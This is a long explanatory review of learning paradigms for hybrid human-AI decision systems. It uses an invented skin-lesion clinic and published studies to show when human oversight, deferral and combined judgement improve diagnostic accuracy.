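# Learning paradigms for hybrid human-AI decision systems: human oversight, learning to abstain, and learning together

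## What a hybrid decision system is, and three ways to train one

In a hybrid decision system, a person and a machine-learning model both contribute to the same decisions. A dermatologist and an image classifier may examine the same photographs of moles, a moderator and a text classifier may screen the same forum posts, or a judge may consult a computed risk score when deciding on bail. In many such settings, the law or caution rules out leaving the decision to a model alone. Another reason to combine them is the hope that together they will do better than either would alone, since people and models tend to make mistakes on different cases.

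Mazzoni, Pellungrini and Guidotti (2024), in *Bridging the Gap in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, described "hybrid decision-making system" as an umbrella term for algorithms with quite different aims and found no consensus on its meaning. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, distinguish three ways of building such a system. In human oversight, the model answers every case and a person accepts or overrides each answer. In learning to abstain, the model learns not to answer some cases and leaves them to someone else. In learning together, the person and the model exchange answers, reasons and corrections, and each changes as a result.

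### The gate and the system loss

Let x be a case, such as a photograph of a mole, and y the right diagnosis. The model's answer is f(x). The doctor's answer is h(x, z), where z stands for whatever the doctor knows and the model does not: the patient's history, say, or the feel of the lesion. The gate, g(x), is the rule that decides, case by case, whether the model or the doctor answers. It equals 0 when the model answers and 1 when the doctor does. A loss function ℓ puts a number on how bad an answer is. Punzi and colleagues write the loss of the whole system as a sum:

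$$L(x, y) = \mathbb{1}[g(x)=0]\;\ell(f(x), y) \;+\; \mathbb{1}[g(x)=1]\;\ell(h(x,z), y)$$

The symbol 𝟙[·] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false, so only one term counts for each case. L is the model's loss on cases the gate sends to the model, and the doctor's loss on cases it sends to the doctor. With the simplest loss, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average of L over many cases is the whole system's error rate. Designers can also add the cost of the doctor's time to the second term.

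A model's mistake on a case that goes to the doctor does not add to the system's errors, so a model with mediocre overall accuracy can still work well in the system if it is accurate on the cases it keeps. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) set out an early form of this loss. It treated the person as a fixed black box, so training could fit the model and the gate to the person but could not change the person. The Pisa group keeps that arrangement for learning to abstain. In practice, training minimises a smooth substitute for the error count, called a surrogate loss, because the count itself changes in jumps as the model's parameters change.

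The formula always gives either the model's answer or the doctor's, whereas a real team can average two numerical estimates or settle on a diagnosis that neither member first proposed, as *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out. The gate also chooses between them using only the case, before either has answered. The formula therefore leaves out the situation where a doctor reviews the model's answer and may judge the case differently after seeing it.

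### Who answers, who decides and who learns

The taxonomy has gone through three versions. Punzi, Setzu and colleagues wrote the first, *Towards synergistic Human-AI collaboration in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, for a workshop on hybrid human-machine learning in Turin in September 2023. They named the paradigms "human oversight over algorithms", "humans and Socratic machines" and "human-AI collaboration". Their Socratic machine withholds its answer when its confidence is too low or when a person would probably do better. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Meet Human*, introduced names close to the present ones and used content moderation as the example. The 2026 version, in *ACM Computing Surveys*, uses the detection of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, as its example.

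| Paradigm | Who answers | Who decides whose answer stands | Who learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | The model, on every case; the reviewer may replace its answer | The reviewer | Nobody, in the basic form: the model's training ends before review begins |
| Learning to abstain | The model or the person, one per case | The gate | The model and the gate, from past cases; the person stays as they are |
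| Learning together | Both, in repeated exchange | The person | Both: the model from corrections, the person from the model's reasons |

Under human oversight, the dermatologist sees the photograph and the model's prediction, then agrees or disagrees. The dermatologist's judgement is in effect the gate, so the gate is only as reliable as that judgement. A reviewer may, for instance, accept a machine's wrong answers too readily, which researchers call automation bias. Punzi and colleagues give such lapses and the number of predictions to check as the main reasons for letting the model select the cases that need a person.

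Learning to abstain has two forms. In rejection, the model abstains for a fixed penalty, regardless of who handles the case afterwards. Chow had worked out this idea by 1970. In deferral, the model hands the case to a particular person because that person is more likely to get it right, so training needs that person's past answers as well as the correct ones. In the formula, rejection has a constant where deferral has the person's actual loss. The Pisa group gathered about 150 papers on abstention in a first screening and selected 37 on rejection and 63 on deferral. For learning together, they discuss representative works without attempting a systematic review.

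In learning together, the model shows the dermatologist a diagnosis and the reasons for it, perhaps by highlighting the part of the image that most influenced it. If the highlighted part is a ruler next to the mole, the dermatologist can mark it as irrelevant, and the model retrains on the correction. In the simplest formal version, the model's prediction depends on both the image and the information the person supplies, and its parameters change as the person and model interact. This version has no term for changes in the person, although mutual learning distinguishes this paradigm from the others. According to the survey, current systems are largely static and cannot adapt to different people.

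They present the three paradigms as steps towards closer integration, and the 2024 preprint adds that each step extends the person's control. The claim about control is doubtful. Under human oversight, a reviewer can overturn any answer the model gives. Learning to abstain saves the person work, but an expert who receives only deferred cases has no say over the rest. Punzi and colleagues had themselves remarked in 2023 that such an expert is expected to accept the model's other answers blindly.

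Who leads matters as much as how closely the person and the model are integrated. Mazzoni and colleagues illustrate this by comparing deferral with skeptical learning, which they treat as typical of learning together. A deferral system makes most decisions itself and learns from a fixed dataset. In skeptical learning, the person and the model label every case separately. When the labels differ, the system multiplies the model's confidence in each label by the track record of whichever party proposed it. If the model's label scores higher by more than a set margin, the system asks the person whether to switch. The person makes the final decision, and the model trains on the final label every time. *Incremental Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Human-in-the-Loop Decision Support* (2026) draws the same contrast, using the terms machine-driven and human-driven.

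A system can also switch control between the person and the model. Mazzoni and colleagues propose a design called BRIDGET that starts with the person in charge. The model takes over once its recent performance is good enough and the person agrees, and the system offers control back if that performance drops. Their paper describes the design but doesn't report a trial of it.

### What the taxonomy leaves out

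Punzi and colleagues do not count reinforcement learning from human feedback as learning together. In this standard way of training chatbots, people compare or rate a model's outputs, and further training pushes the model towards the outputs they prefer. Communication runs only from people to the model, and the model's decision process stays hidden. The training also teaches the model to imitate human preferences so that its decisions can replace the person's, whereas learning together aims at a system in which both keep contributing to decisions. On their account, ordinary conversation with a language model does not qualify either, mainly because a user's corrections do not permanently change the model.

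The distinction is less clear than this suggests. The same survey also places reinforcement learning from human feedback in a "first family" of learning-together architectures, in which the machine is in control and people mostly help it improve. That family also includes active learning, where the model selects uncertain cases for people to label. The more reliable distinction is what the feedback is about. A person who rates outputs tells the model which answer is better, while a person who corrects an explanation tells it which reasons were bad.

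The main part of the survey is also limited to discriminative models, meaning classifiers and other models that choose a label or a score and do not compose text. Part of the reasoning is that accuracy, calibration and cost are well defined for such tasks. This is a sound practical reason, because the system loss above needs a y to compare answers with. The survey also describes generative models as too unpredictable for high-stakes decisions. Some of the evidence it cites comes from tests of GPT-4, a 2023 model, and is of little use for judging the models of late 2026.

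### A skin-lesion clinic

A small invented example illustrates the arithmetic of these systems. A clinic photographs suspicious skin lesions and must classify each as malignant or benign. The lesions come in three types, and the model and the doctor have different strengths.

| Type | Share of cases | Model right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 95% | 90% |
| B | 30% | 60% | 85% |
| C | 10% | 55% | 50% |

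Type A might be common, well-photographed lesions. Type B might be lesions whose diagnosis depends on the patient's history, which a photograph doesn't show. Type C is hard for everyone, and the doctor does no better than chance. Madras and colleagues describe a case of this kind, in which a model is poor at detecting non-pigmented melanoma and the doctor is even worse. The model should answer in such cases despite its uncertainty, because handing them to the doctor makes an error more likely.

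The four scores below rest on two more assumptions. First, the model attaches a confidence to each answer that equals its accuracy on that lesion type: 95% on A, 60% on B and 55% on C. Second, the model's errors and the doctor's errors are independent within each type, so the doctor is equally likely to be wrong on a type B lesion whether or not the model is wrong.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Share right |
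|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.55 | 80.5% |
| Doctor alone | 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.50 | 84.5% |
| Best assignment by type (A and C to the model, B to the doctor) | 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.55 | 88.0% |
| A judge who always knows which of the two is right | 1 − (0.60 × 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.15 + 0.10 × 0.45 × 0.50) | about 95.7% |

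Out of 2,000 patients, the model alone gets 390 wrong, the doctor alone 310, and the best assignment 240. The judge gets only 87 wrong, the cases where the model and the doctor both err. Such a judge is impossible in practice because they would have to know the diagnosis already, but 87 is the fewest errors anyone can make by choosing between the two answers.

That ceiling depends heavily on the errors being independent. If they overlapped as much as the accuracies allow, the party who is better on each type would be wrong only when the other was wrong too, and the judge would score 88.0%, no more than the simple assignment by type. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) makes a similar independence assumption in its baseline model and describes it as an idealised setting in which neither party sees the other's output before answering,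 so it does not cover a doctor who reads the model's verdict first.

Campagner and colleagues also distinguish delegating a case from combining two judgements. Deferral delegates, so one party produces the final answer. Combination uses both answers, but in the clinic this does not by itself improve accuracy. If all anyone knows about a lesion is its type and how often each party is right on that type, the best way to settle a disagreement is to follow the party with the better record, which again gives 88.0%. Getting closer to 95.7% requires some further clue about the individual case, such as a doctor's sense that this particular verdict looks wrong.

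### Calibration, augmentation and synergy

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The clinic's model is calibrated by construction, but real models often are not. Punzi and colleagues note that classical training methods aim at prediction and ignore whether confidence is realistic, so users overestimate the model.

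Calibration is also not enough for a gate. A model that gave every lesion a confidence of 80.5% would be perfectly calibrated over the clinic's patients, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which lesions to pass on. Even the clinic's better-informed model has nearly the same confidence on types B and C, at 60% and 55%. The gate should pass on type B, where the doctor is much better than the model, and leave type C to the model, where the doctor is slightly worse, but the model's confidence contains no information about the doctor.

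The remaining two terms describe how well the human and AI perform together. Augmentation means that they do better than the human alone. Synergy, also called complementarity, means that they do better than both the human alone and the AI alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) explain that augmentation is a sensible measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Where the AI could do the job alone, they say, most people who praise human-AI teams mean synergy, because without it one would simply use the better of the two.

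Over the clinic as a whole, the doctor is more accurate than the model, so any improvement on the doctor's 84.5% counts as both augmentation and synergy. On type A the model is more accurate, and the two measures can differ. Suppose the doctor reviews the model's answers there and the final diagnosis is right 93% of the time. That beats the doctor's 90% but falls short of the model's 95%, so it is augmentation without synergy, and patients would have done better with no review. This pattern is common. Vaccaro and colleagues found it on average across 106 experiments, and Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found it again in a much larger and almost entirely new set of studies on generative AI.

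Campagner and colleagues proved that, if the final answer always follows the person and the model when they agree, the pair achieves synergy exactly when two conditions hold. The person must be right in more than half of the disagreements settled in the person's favor, and the model must be right in more than half of those settled in the model's favor.

The best assignment in the clinic passes this test. The model and the doctor disagree on 526 of 2,000 patients. In the 258 disagreements of type B, the doctor's answer is final. It is right 204 times and wrong 54 times, which gives 150 more correct diagnoses than the model working alone. In the other 268, the model's answer is final. It is right 169 times and wrong 99 times, which gives 70 more correct diagnoses than the doctor working alone. The combined accuracy is 88.0%, which is 7.5 percentage points above the model's solo score and 3.5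 above the doctor's.

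## Human oversight: when a reviewer improves on the model

Punzi and colleagues describe the reviewer's role in human oversight as a rule with three inputs: the case x, the model's answer f(x), and the reviewer's extra knowledge z.

$$r(x, f(x), z) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{accept the model's answer} \\ 1 & \text{override it with the reviewer's own} \end{cases}$$

Unlike the gate in the system loss, this rule takes in the model's answer, which can inform the reviewer's judgement or mislead it.

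### The accuracy of a reviewed model

Suppose the doctor in the skin-lesion clinic has an answer in mind for each lesion, the one they would give unaided. Let *a* be the share of lesions on which the doctor and the model are both right, *m* the share on which only the model is right, and *d* the share on which only the doctor is right. Let *p* be the chance that the doctor follows the model when only the model is right, and *q* the chance that the doctor follows it when only the doctor is right. A good reviewer has a high *p* and a low *q*. If the doctor never changes an answer that the model shares, the accuracy of the reviewed system is

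$$T = a + p\,m + (1-q)\,d$$

The model alone scores *a* + *m*, and the doctor alone scores *a* + *d*. Subtracting each from T shows what review adds:

$$T - (a+d) = p\,m - q\,d \qquad\qquad T - (a+m) = (1-q)\,d - (1-p)\,m$$

If *p* and *q* have the same value k, the formula becomes T = k(*a* + *m*) + (1 − k)(*a* + *d*). This is a weighted average of the model's score and the doctor's, so a reviewer who follows the model equally often whether it is right or wrong can do no better than the stronger of the two. To beat both, *p* must exceed *q*, usually by a good margin. Requiring both differences to be positive gives the same two conditions for synergy that Campagner and colleagues proved.

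The doctor and the model are both right on 1,387 of the clinic's 2,000 patients. Only the model is right on 223, only the doctor on 303, and neither on 87. Review is therefore more accurate than the doctor alone when *q* is below (223/303)*p*, or about 0.74*p*. It is more accurate than the model alone when *q* is below about 0.26 + 0.74*p*, which is much easier to meet because the model is less accurate than the doctor.

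| Reviewer | p | q | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 1 | 1 | 80.5% |
| Overrides at every disagreement | 0 | 0 | 84.5% |
| Tosses a coin at every disagreement | 0.5 | 0.5 | 82.5% |
| Follows the model often, even when it is wrong | 0.8 | 0.7 | 82.8% |
| Follows the model often, but much less when it is wrong | 0.8 | 0.4 | 87.4% |
| Follows the model on types A and C only | 0.76 | 0.33 | 88.0% |

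The reviewer in the last row reproduces the best assignment by type. They cannot judge individual lesions at all, yet they do better than everyone else in the table.

A more accurate model is harder for a reviewer to improve on. On type A lesions, where the model is right 95% of the time and the doctor 90%, a doctor with a *q* of 0.4 must have a *p* above 0.72 to improve on the model. If the model were right 99% of the time, even a doctor who never wrongly followed it would have to accept more than 90% of its right answers when the two disagreed to improve on it.

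These rates can be estimated from real readings. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 ear specialists and residents in Seoul diagnosed 100 images, first alone and three months later with a classifier's answers. On the main diagnosis, their first answer differed from the classifier's in 499 of 1,300 readings. They switched to the classifier's answer in 395 of these, and 379 of the switches were correct. The published counts imply a *p* of about 0.85 and a *q* of about 0.3.

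The readers' accuracy rose from 64.1% to 90.1%, but the classifier alone scored 95.0%. At that *q*, the readers would have needed a *p* of about 0.93 to beat it. The gain may be somewhat inflated because everyone read without help first and had three months to improve. The formula is also a simplification, since in 33 readings a clinician abandoned a correct answer that the classifier shared, probably because people do not always read an image the same way twice.

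### What the case for oversight assumes

The usual argument for review is that a competent person who checks a model's answers will catch some of its mistakes, so a reviewed model is safer than an unreviewed one. This holds only if the reviewer can tell the model's wrong answers from its right ones, which means that *p* is well above *q*. The reviewer also needs time to look and the authority to overrule. Finally, the reviewer's errors must fall on different cases from the model's. Otherwise *d* is small and the reviewer has few right answers to put in place of wrong ones.

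### Accepting wrong answers

Automation bias corresponds to a high *q* in the formula. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* identifies a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of its size. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers.

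Inexperienced readers thus lost about three quarters of the answers they would otherwise have got right, and very experienced readers lost a little under half. Since 0.74*p* can never exceed 0.74, a reviewer in the clinic with a *q* of 0.75 would do worse than the unaided doctor, even if they accepted every right answer the model gave. However, the suggestions were staged, and a 30% error rate straight after a perfect run may not resemble any product in use.

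A model can also start well and then fail, for example when a hospital changes its equipment. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether reviewers notice. They describe their 48 participants, recruited in Germany, as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI's recommendations. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but set its recommendations to be right 90% of the time in the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last ten, the sound and the picture on the screen also came from different recordings, as an extra sign of a malfunction.

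The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first of four blocks to 58% in the last. They did worse than the AI in the first block but better in the other three, so they were catching some of its errors. In those three blocks, they still did worse than participants who had not yet seen the AI's answers. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

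Showing reviewers the outcomes of their decisions may not be enough to teach them when to distrust a model. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), most physicians still followed wrong labels even though they saw after each decision whether the patient had recovered. Across two experiments, 223 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half barely sensitive, but both groups responded identically.

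In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others, but the correct rating was 50 for both groups. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug, so the correct rating was 0. The physicians rated it at 67.6 for one group and 47.2 for the other.

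The first result is weaker than it looks because an average physician saw about 27 treated patients with one label and 17 with the other, too few to rule out a real difference in recovery. The physicians also didn't know how well validated the AI was, and it is reasonable to defer to a classification when one knows nothing about the disease. The second result is harder to justify. In the "barely sensitive" group, the average physician saw 70% of about 19 untreated patients recover, the same rate as among the treated ones, and still rated the drug as moderately effective. All the physicians were self-described doctors on an online survey platform, and the task was far simpler than clinical work.

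### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A common remedy for automation bias is cognitive forcing, which makes reviewers think a case through before they can rely on the AI. The simplest version requires them to record their own answer before seeing the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reported that such measures can reduce overreliance.

Schlicker and colleagues expected people to override more of an AI's errors if they made their own decision before seeing its recommendation. In their trial, half of the participants saw the recommendation first. The other half classified each sound unaided, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer. This second group did no better overall. In the final block, where the AI was always wrong, those who had decided first scored 52% and those who had seen the AI's answer first scored 65%.

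The ratings of confidence and trust suggest a reason. In the group that answered first, unaided accuracy stayed roughly level, but participants' confidence in their own answers fell, and it fell earlier than their trust in the AI. The researchers tentatively suggest that many participants doubted themselves when their answers kept clashing with the AI's, perhaps because they had heard that the AI was 96% accurate. With 24 people in each group and ten recordings in each block, the 13-point gap in the last block is too uncertain to show that deciding first does harm, but it does count against relying on the practice as a safeguard. Schlicker and colleagues add that deciding first might still be worth the extra time if it helps doctors keep their unaided skills.

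### Rejecting right answers

Algorithm aversion, the opposite failing, is the tendency to reject a machine's correct answers too readily, which lowers *p*. Punzi and colleagues note that it appears no matter how well the machine performs, and that reviewers reject more of its answers each time they notice a mistake.

*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* had five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds with and without an AI. Half the patients had severe narrowing of the aortic valve, and the AI flagged all of them. The cardiologists misdiagnosed severe narrowing in 20.6% of readings without the AI and did only slightly better with it. Most of their errors involved a form of the disease in which one of the usual measurements looks reassuring, and they kept making those errors after the AI had pointed to the right diagnosis. They were faster and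 more consistent with the AI.

Doctors can also be right to reject the classifier's diagnosis. In the Seoul study, when doctors saw that the classifier disagreed and either kept their own diagnosis or chose a third, they were right in 33 of 104 readings. Otology professors were right in 11 of 26 and junior residents in 8 of 48. The samples are small, but they suggest that letting doctors overrule the classifier is more useful when they are experienced.

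*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), an early trial with a language model, found a similar loss. It randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work through written cases using their usual reference sources, either with or without GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 working alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and is long out of date, but the trial is still useful as an example of people gaining little from a stronger adviser.

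### Time, authority and attention

A reviewer who can detect errors may still lack the means to act on them. In a commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen name four conditions for real oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and a practical way to intervene. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in a *Lancet* viewpoint, which the health-information forum HIFA posted as *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), that time pressure and institutional constraints often reduce review to cursory approval. Neither piece measures how often this happens.

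Giving reviewers time does not guarantee that they will look closely. The Seoul clinicians had up to a minute for each image but took a median of three seconds, with or without the classifier. Checking also takes effort and rarely finds an error when the model is good. On the clinic's type A lesions, the model is wrong once in 20 cases, so a reviewer who accepts every prediction will usually be right and may never learn of the errors.

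In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists in a US hospital system through 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The hospitals introduced an AI that moved suspicious scans to the top of the queue and marked the suspected clot. Overall, radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of its positive findings in the first year, but only 12% by the second.

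The drop may mean that radiologists learned the AI was usually right, or that they stopped checking. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say their data fit either explanation. As the formula shows, a rejection rate cannot distinguish the two, because learning and complacency both make a reviewer accept more. Only the balance between *p* and *q* differs. Suppose the clinic's doctor moves from a *p* of 0.6 and a *q* of 0.3 to a *p* of 0.9 and a *q* of 0.7. The doctor then overrides much less often, and the share of correct diagnoses falls from 86.6% to 83.9%.

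Other figures from the same hospitals are somewhat reassuring. Each radiologist's monthly volume of these scans almost doubled, but the average time from order to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours and patient deaths did not noticeably change. However, mortality is a crude measure of diagnostic accuracy, and the study describes what happened after the rollout without isolating the AI's effect. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings even after years of use, while others accepted nearly all of them, so a hospital's "radiologist review" safeguard can mean many different practices.

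### Errors the reviewer shares with the model

The clinic calculations so far assume that the doctor's errors are independent of the model's within each type of lesion. If their errors overlapped as much as the accuracies allow, only the model would be right on 3.5% of lesions and only the doctor on 7.5%. A reviewer with a *p* of 0.8 and a *q* of 0.4 would then score 84.3%, just below the unaided doctor, compared with 87.4% under independence. To beat the doctor, the reviewer would need a *q* below about 0.47*p*.

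When the reviewer and the model look at the same image, their information is likely to overlap. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied what happens when reviewers fail to allow for this. They hired 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients, with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI had been trained on X-rays alone. The researchers judged each reading against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because no definitive test exists for most of the conditions.

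The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but access to its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. Access to clinical history cut their average distance from the expert standard by 4%, so they were able to use information that the AI lacked. The predictions improved readings when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but made them worse when the AI was uncertain or when the radiologist had been confident that nothing was wrong.

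Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with a model of how people combine evidence. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. On this scale, independent pieces of evidence simply add up:

$$\text{log-odds with AI} = w_{\text{AI}} \times (\text{evidence from the AI}) + w_{\text{own}} \times (\text{log-odds without AI})$$

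An ideal reasoner gives a weight of 1 to both the AI and their own view, and counts as evidence only what the AI adds to what they already know. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own view. The researchers call this underweighting of the AI "automation neglect". It resembles algorithm aversion, though most of the radiologists who answered a closing survey thought the AI was accurate.

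The harm comes from a second mistake, since underweighting alone would still move estimates closer to the truth. In what the researchers call signal dependence neglect, the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as new evidence, although it came from the X-ray they had just read. Suppose that a condition appears on 10% of X-rays, a radiologist has noticed a suspicious shadow, and the AI puts the chance of disease at 30%. That figure is above the base rate, but it may be a reason to worry less, because the AI's prediction already reflects the same shadow and could easily have been much higher. When the AI gave middling predictions, the radiologists' estimates went up on average, while the ideal reasoner's would have gone down.

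The AI in this experiment dates from 2019, and the main analysis covers only two broad conditions. Radiologists would still be prone to the same mistake with a stronger model that reads the same image. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these errors, most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist who has not seen its prediction. They estimate that an ideal reasoner combining the AI's prediction with the radiologist's own assessment would have scored well above either alone, but the radiologists did not achieve this gain.

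### Policies that require a person

Governments often adopt human oversight as a legal safeguard. Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and found that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them. As a result, requiring oversight makes faulty algorithms look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility onto the human overseer. Green proposed that agencies be required to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the case before adoption.

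Later experiments have strengthened Green's first point, but they do not show that review is useless. The Seoul clinicians gained 26 percentage points from their classifier, and the heart-sound participants caught some of a failing AI's errors. The evidence supports the demand that anyone who relies on a reviewer measure *p* and *q* for the people and tool involved.

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. It mainly requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions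 by name. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 does not require a person to check every output or set a minimum number of errors an overseer must catch. The heart-sound trial is relevant to its requirement about malfunctions. Participants had received details of the AI's training data and validation results, which are meant to help people oversee a system, but most still missed a complete breakdown. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers should share the task of oversight because, unlike a single doctor, they can track a system's performance across thousands of patients.

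The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (2026). The earlier date covers uses the Act lists directly, such as hiring and credit scoring. The later one covers AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including many medical devices, so a clinic with a skin-lesion classifier would probably have until August 2028.

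## Building the reviewer into the model's training

The reviewers so far worked with models that developers had trained to be right as often as possible, as if nobody would check the answers. Developers can also take the reviewer into account by training a model to improve the whole team's results, avoiding updates that invalidate what users have learned about it, and fitting its stated confidence to the person who reads it. When a system learns by trial and error, a person can step in during training.

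### Training for the team's payoff

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, studied a user who sees a model's answer and its confidence, then either accepts the answer or solves the case alone. A right final decision earns 1 and a wrong one costs β. Solving the case costs a further λ in time and effort, and the user who does so is right with probability *a*. If the model's confidence is c, and it is calibrated, the average payoffs are

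$$\text{accept: } c-(1-c)\beta=(1+\beta)c-\beta \qquad \text{solve: } a-(1-a)\beta-\lambda=(1+\beta)a-\beta-\lambda$$

Accepting is at least as good when (1 + β)c ≥ (1 + β)*a* − λ. Dividing by 1 + β gives the rule for the user:

$$\text{accept when}\quad c \;\ge\; a-\frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}$$

The user should accept answers from a model that is slightly less reliable than they are, because accepting saves effort. The more serious a mistake would be, the closer the model's reliability must be to the user's.

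In the skin-lesion clinic, suppose that a right answer gains 1 point, a mistake loses 1 point (β = 1), and solving a case takes off 0.1 points. Suppose also that the doctor expects an 84.5% chance of being right on every lesion. The threshold is then 0.845 − 0.05, or 79.5%. The doctor accepts the model's answers on type A, where its confidence is 95%, and solves types B and C alone. The table compares the clinic's model with two invented models whose confidence on each type equals their accuracy.

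| Model | Right on A, B, C | Model alone | Doctor with model | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic's model | 95%, 60%, 55% | 80.5% | 87.5% | 0.71 |
| Better on type B | 95%, 75%, 55% | 85.0% | 87.5% | 0.71 |
| Better on type A, worse elsewhere | 98%, 50%, 50% | 78.8% | 89.3% | 0.75 |

The second model is the most accurate of the three, but it adds nothing because the doctor still ignores it on type B. The third is the least accurate but helps the doctor most, because all its extra mistakes are on lesions that the doctor handles anyway. Developers face this choice when a model is too simple to be accurate on every kind of case.

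Bansal and colleagues turned the argument into a training objective. When the model's confidence reaches the threshold, its score for a case is given by the accept formula, with c as the probability it gave to the correct answer. Below the threshold, the score is a constant, the user's average payoff from working alone. An untrained model is unsure about nearly every case, so small changes to it leave its score at this constant, and training can't improve it. The researchers therefore started from a model they had already trained for accuracy.

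They tested the method on two synthetic datasets and four real ones, on credit lending, credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. In the main test, the simulated user was always right. Solving a case lowered the payoff by 0.5 and a mistake lowered it by 1, so the threshold was 75% and a user working alone had a payoff of 0.5 per case. Compared with ordinary training, the method changed the expected payoff on the real datasets by between −0.027 and +0.066 per case. The largest gain was on the hospital data. It roughly doubled, to 0.127, when the user was right only 80% of the time, and disappeared when a mistake lowered the payoff by 5 instead of 1.

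Even these modest gains are doubtful. The expected payoff is calculated from the probability the model gave to the right answer, so it can rise when the model only becomes more confident in answers it already had right. The payoff that users would have earned fell on all four real datasets, with both kinds of model tested. On credit risk, the retrained model was uncertain about every case and left them all to the user. This raised the expected payoff from 0.487 to 0.5, but lowered the earned payoff from 0.575 to 0.5. An exhaustive search among very simple classifiers for the highest earned payoff found gains of at most 0.007 on real data.

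These experiments involved no real people, only a simulated user who trusts the model's confidence completely and is equally accurate on every case. In the clinic, a doctor who knew their own accuracy on each type of case would also accept the model's answers on type C, and the clinic would reach 88.0% with its original model. Bansal and colleagues also warn that accepting every confident answer without thought would be dangerous in practice, because a model can be confidently wrong when conditions change. The argument that accuracy alone is the wrong target is sound, but their experiments do not show that the new objective helps real users.

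### Updates that don't upset what users have learned

Users also learn from experience where a model tends to fail, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), a workshop version of *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, gives the example of a doctor who uses a model to predict which patients will return to hospital. The model is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor knows that it is reliable for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor keeps trusting its predictions for them.

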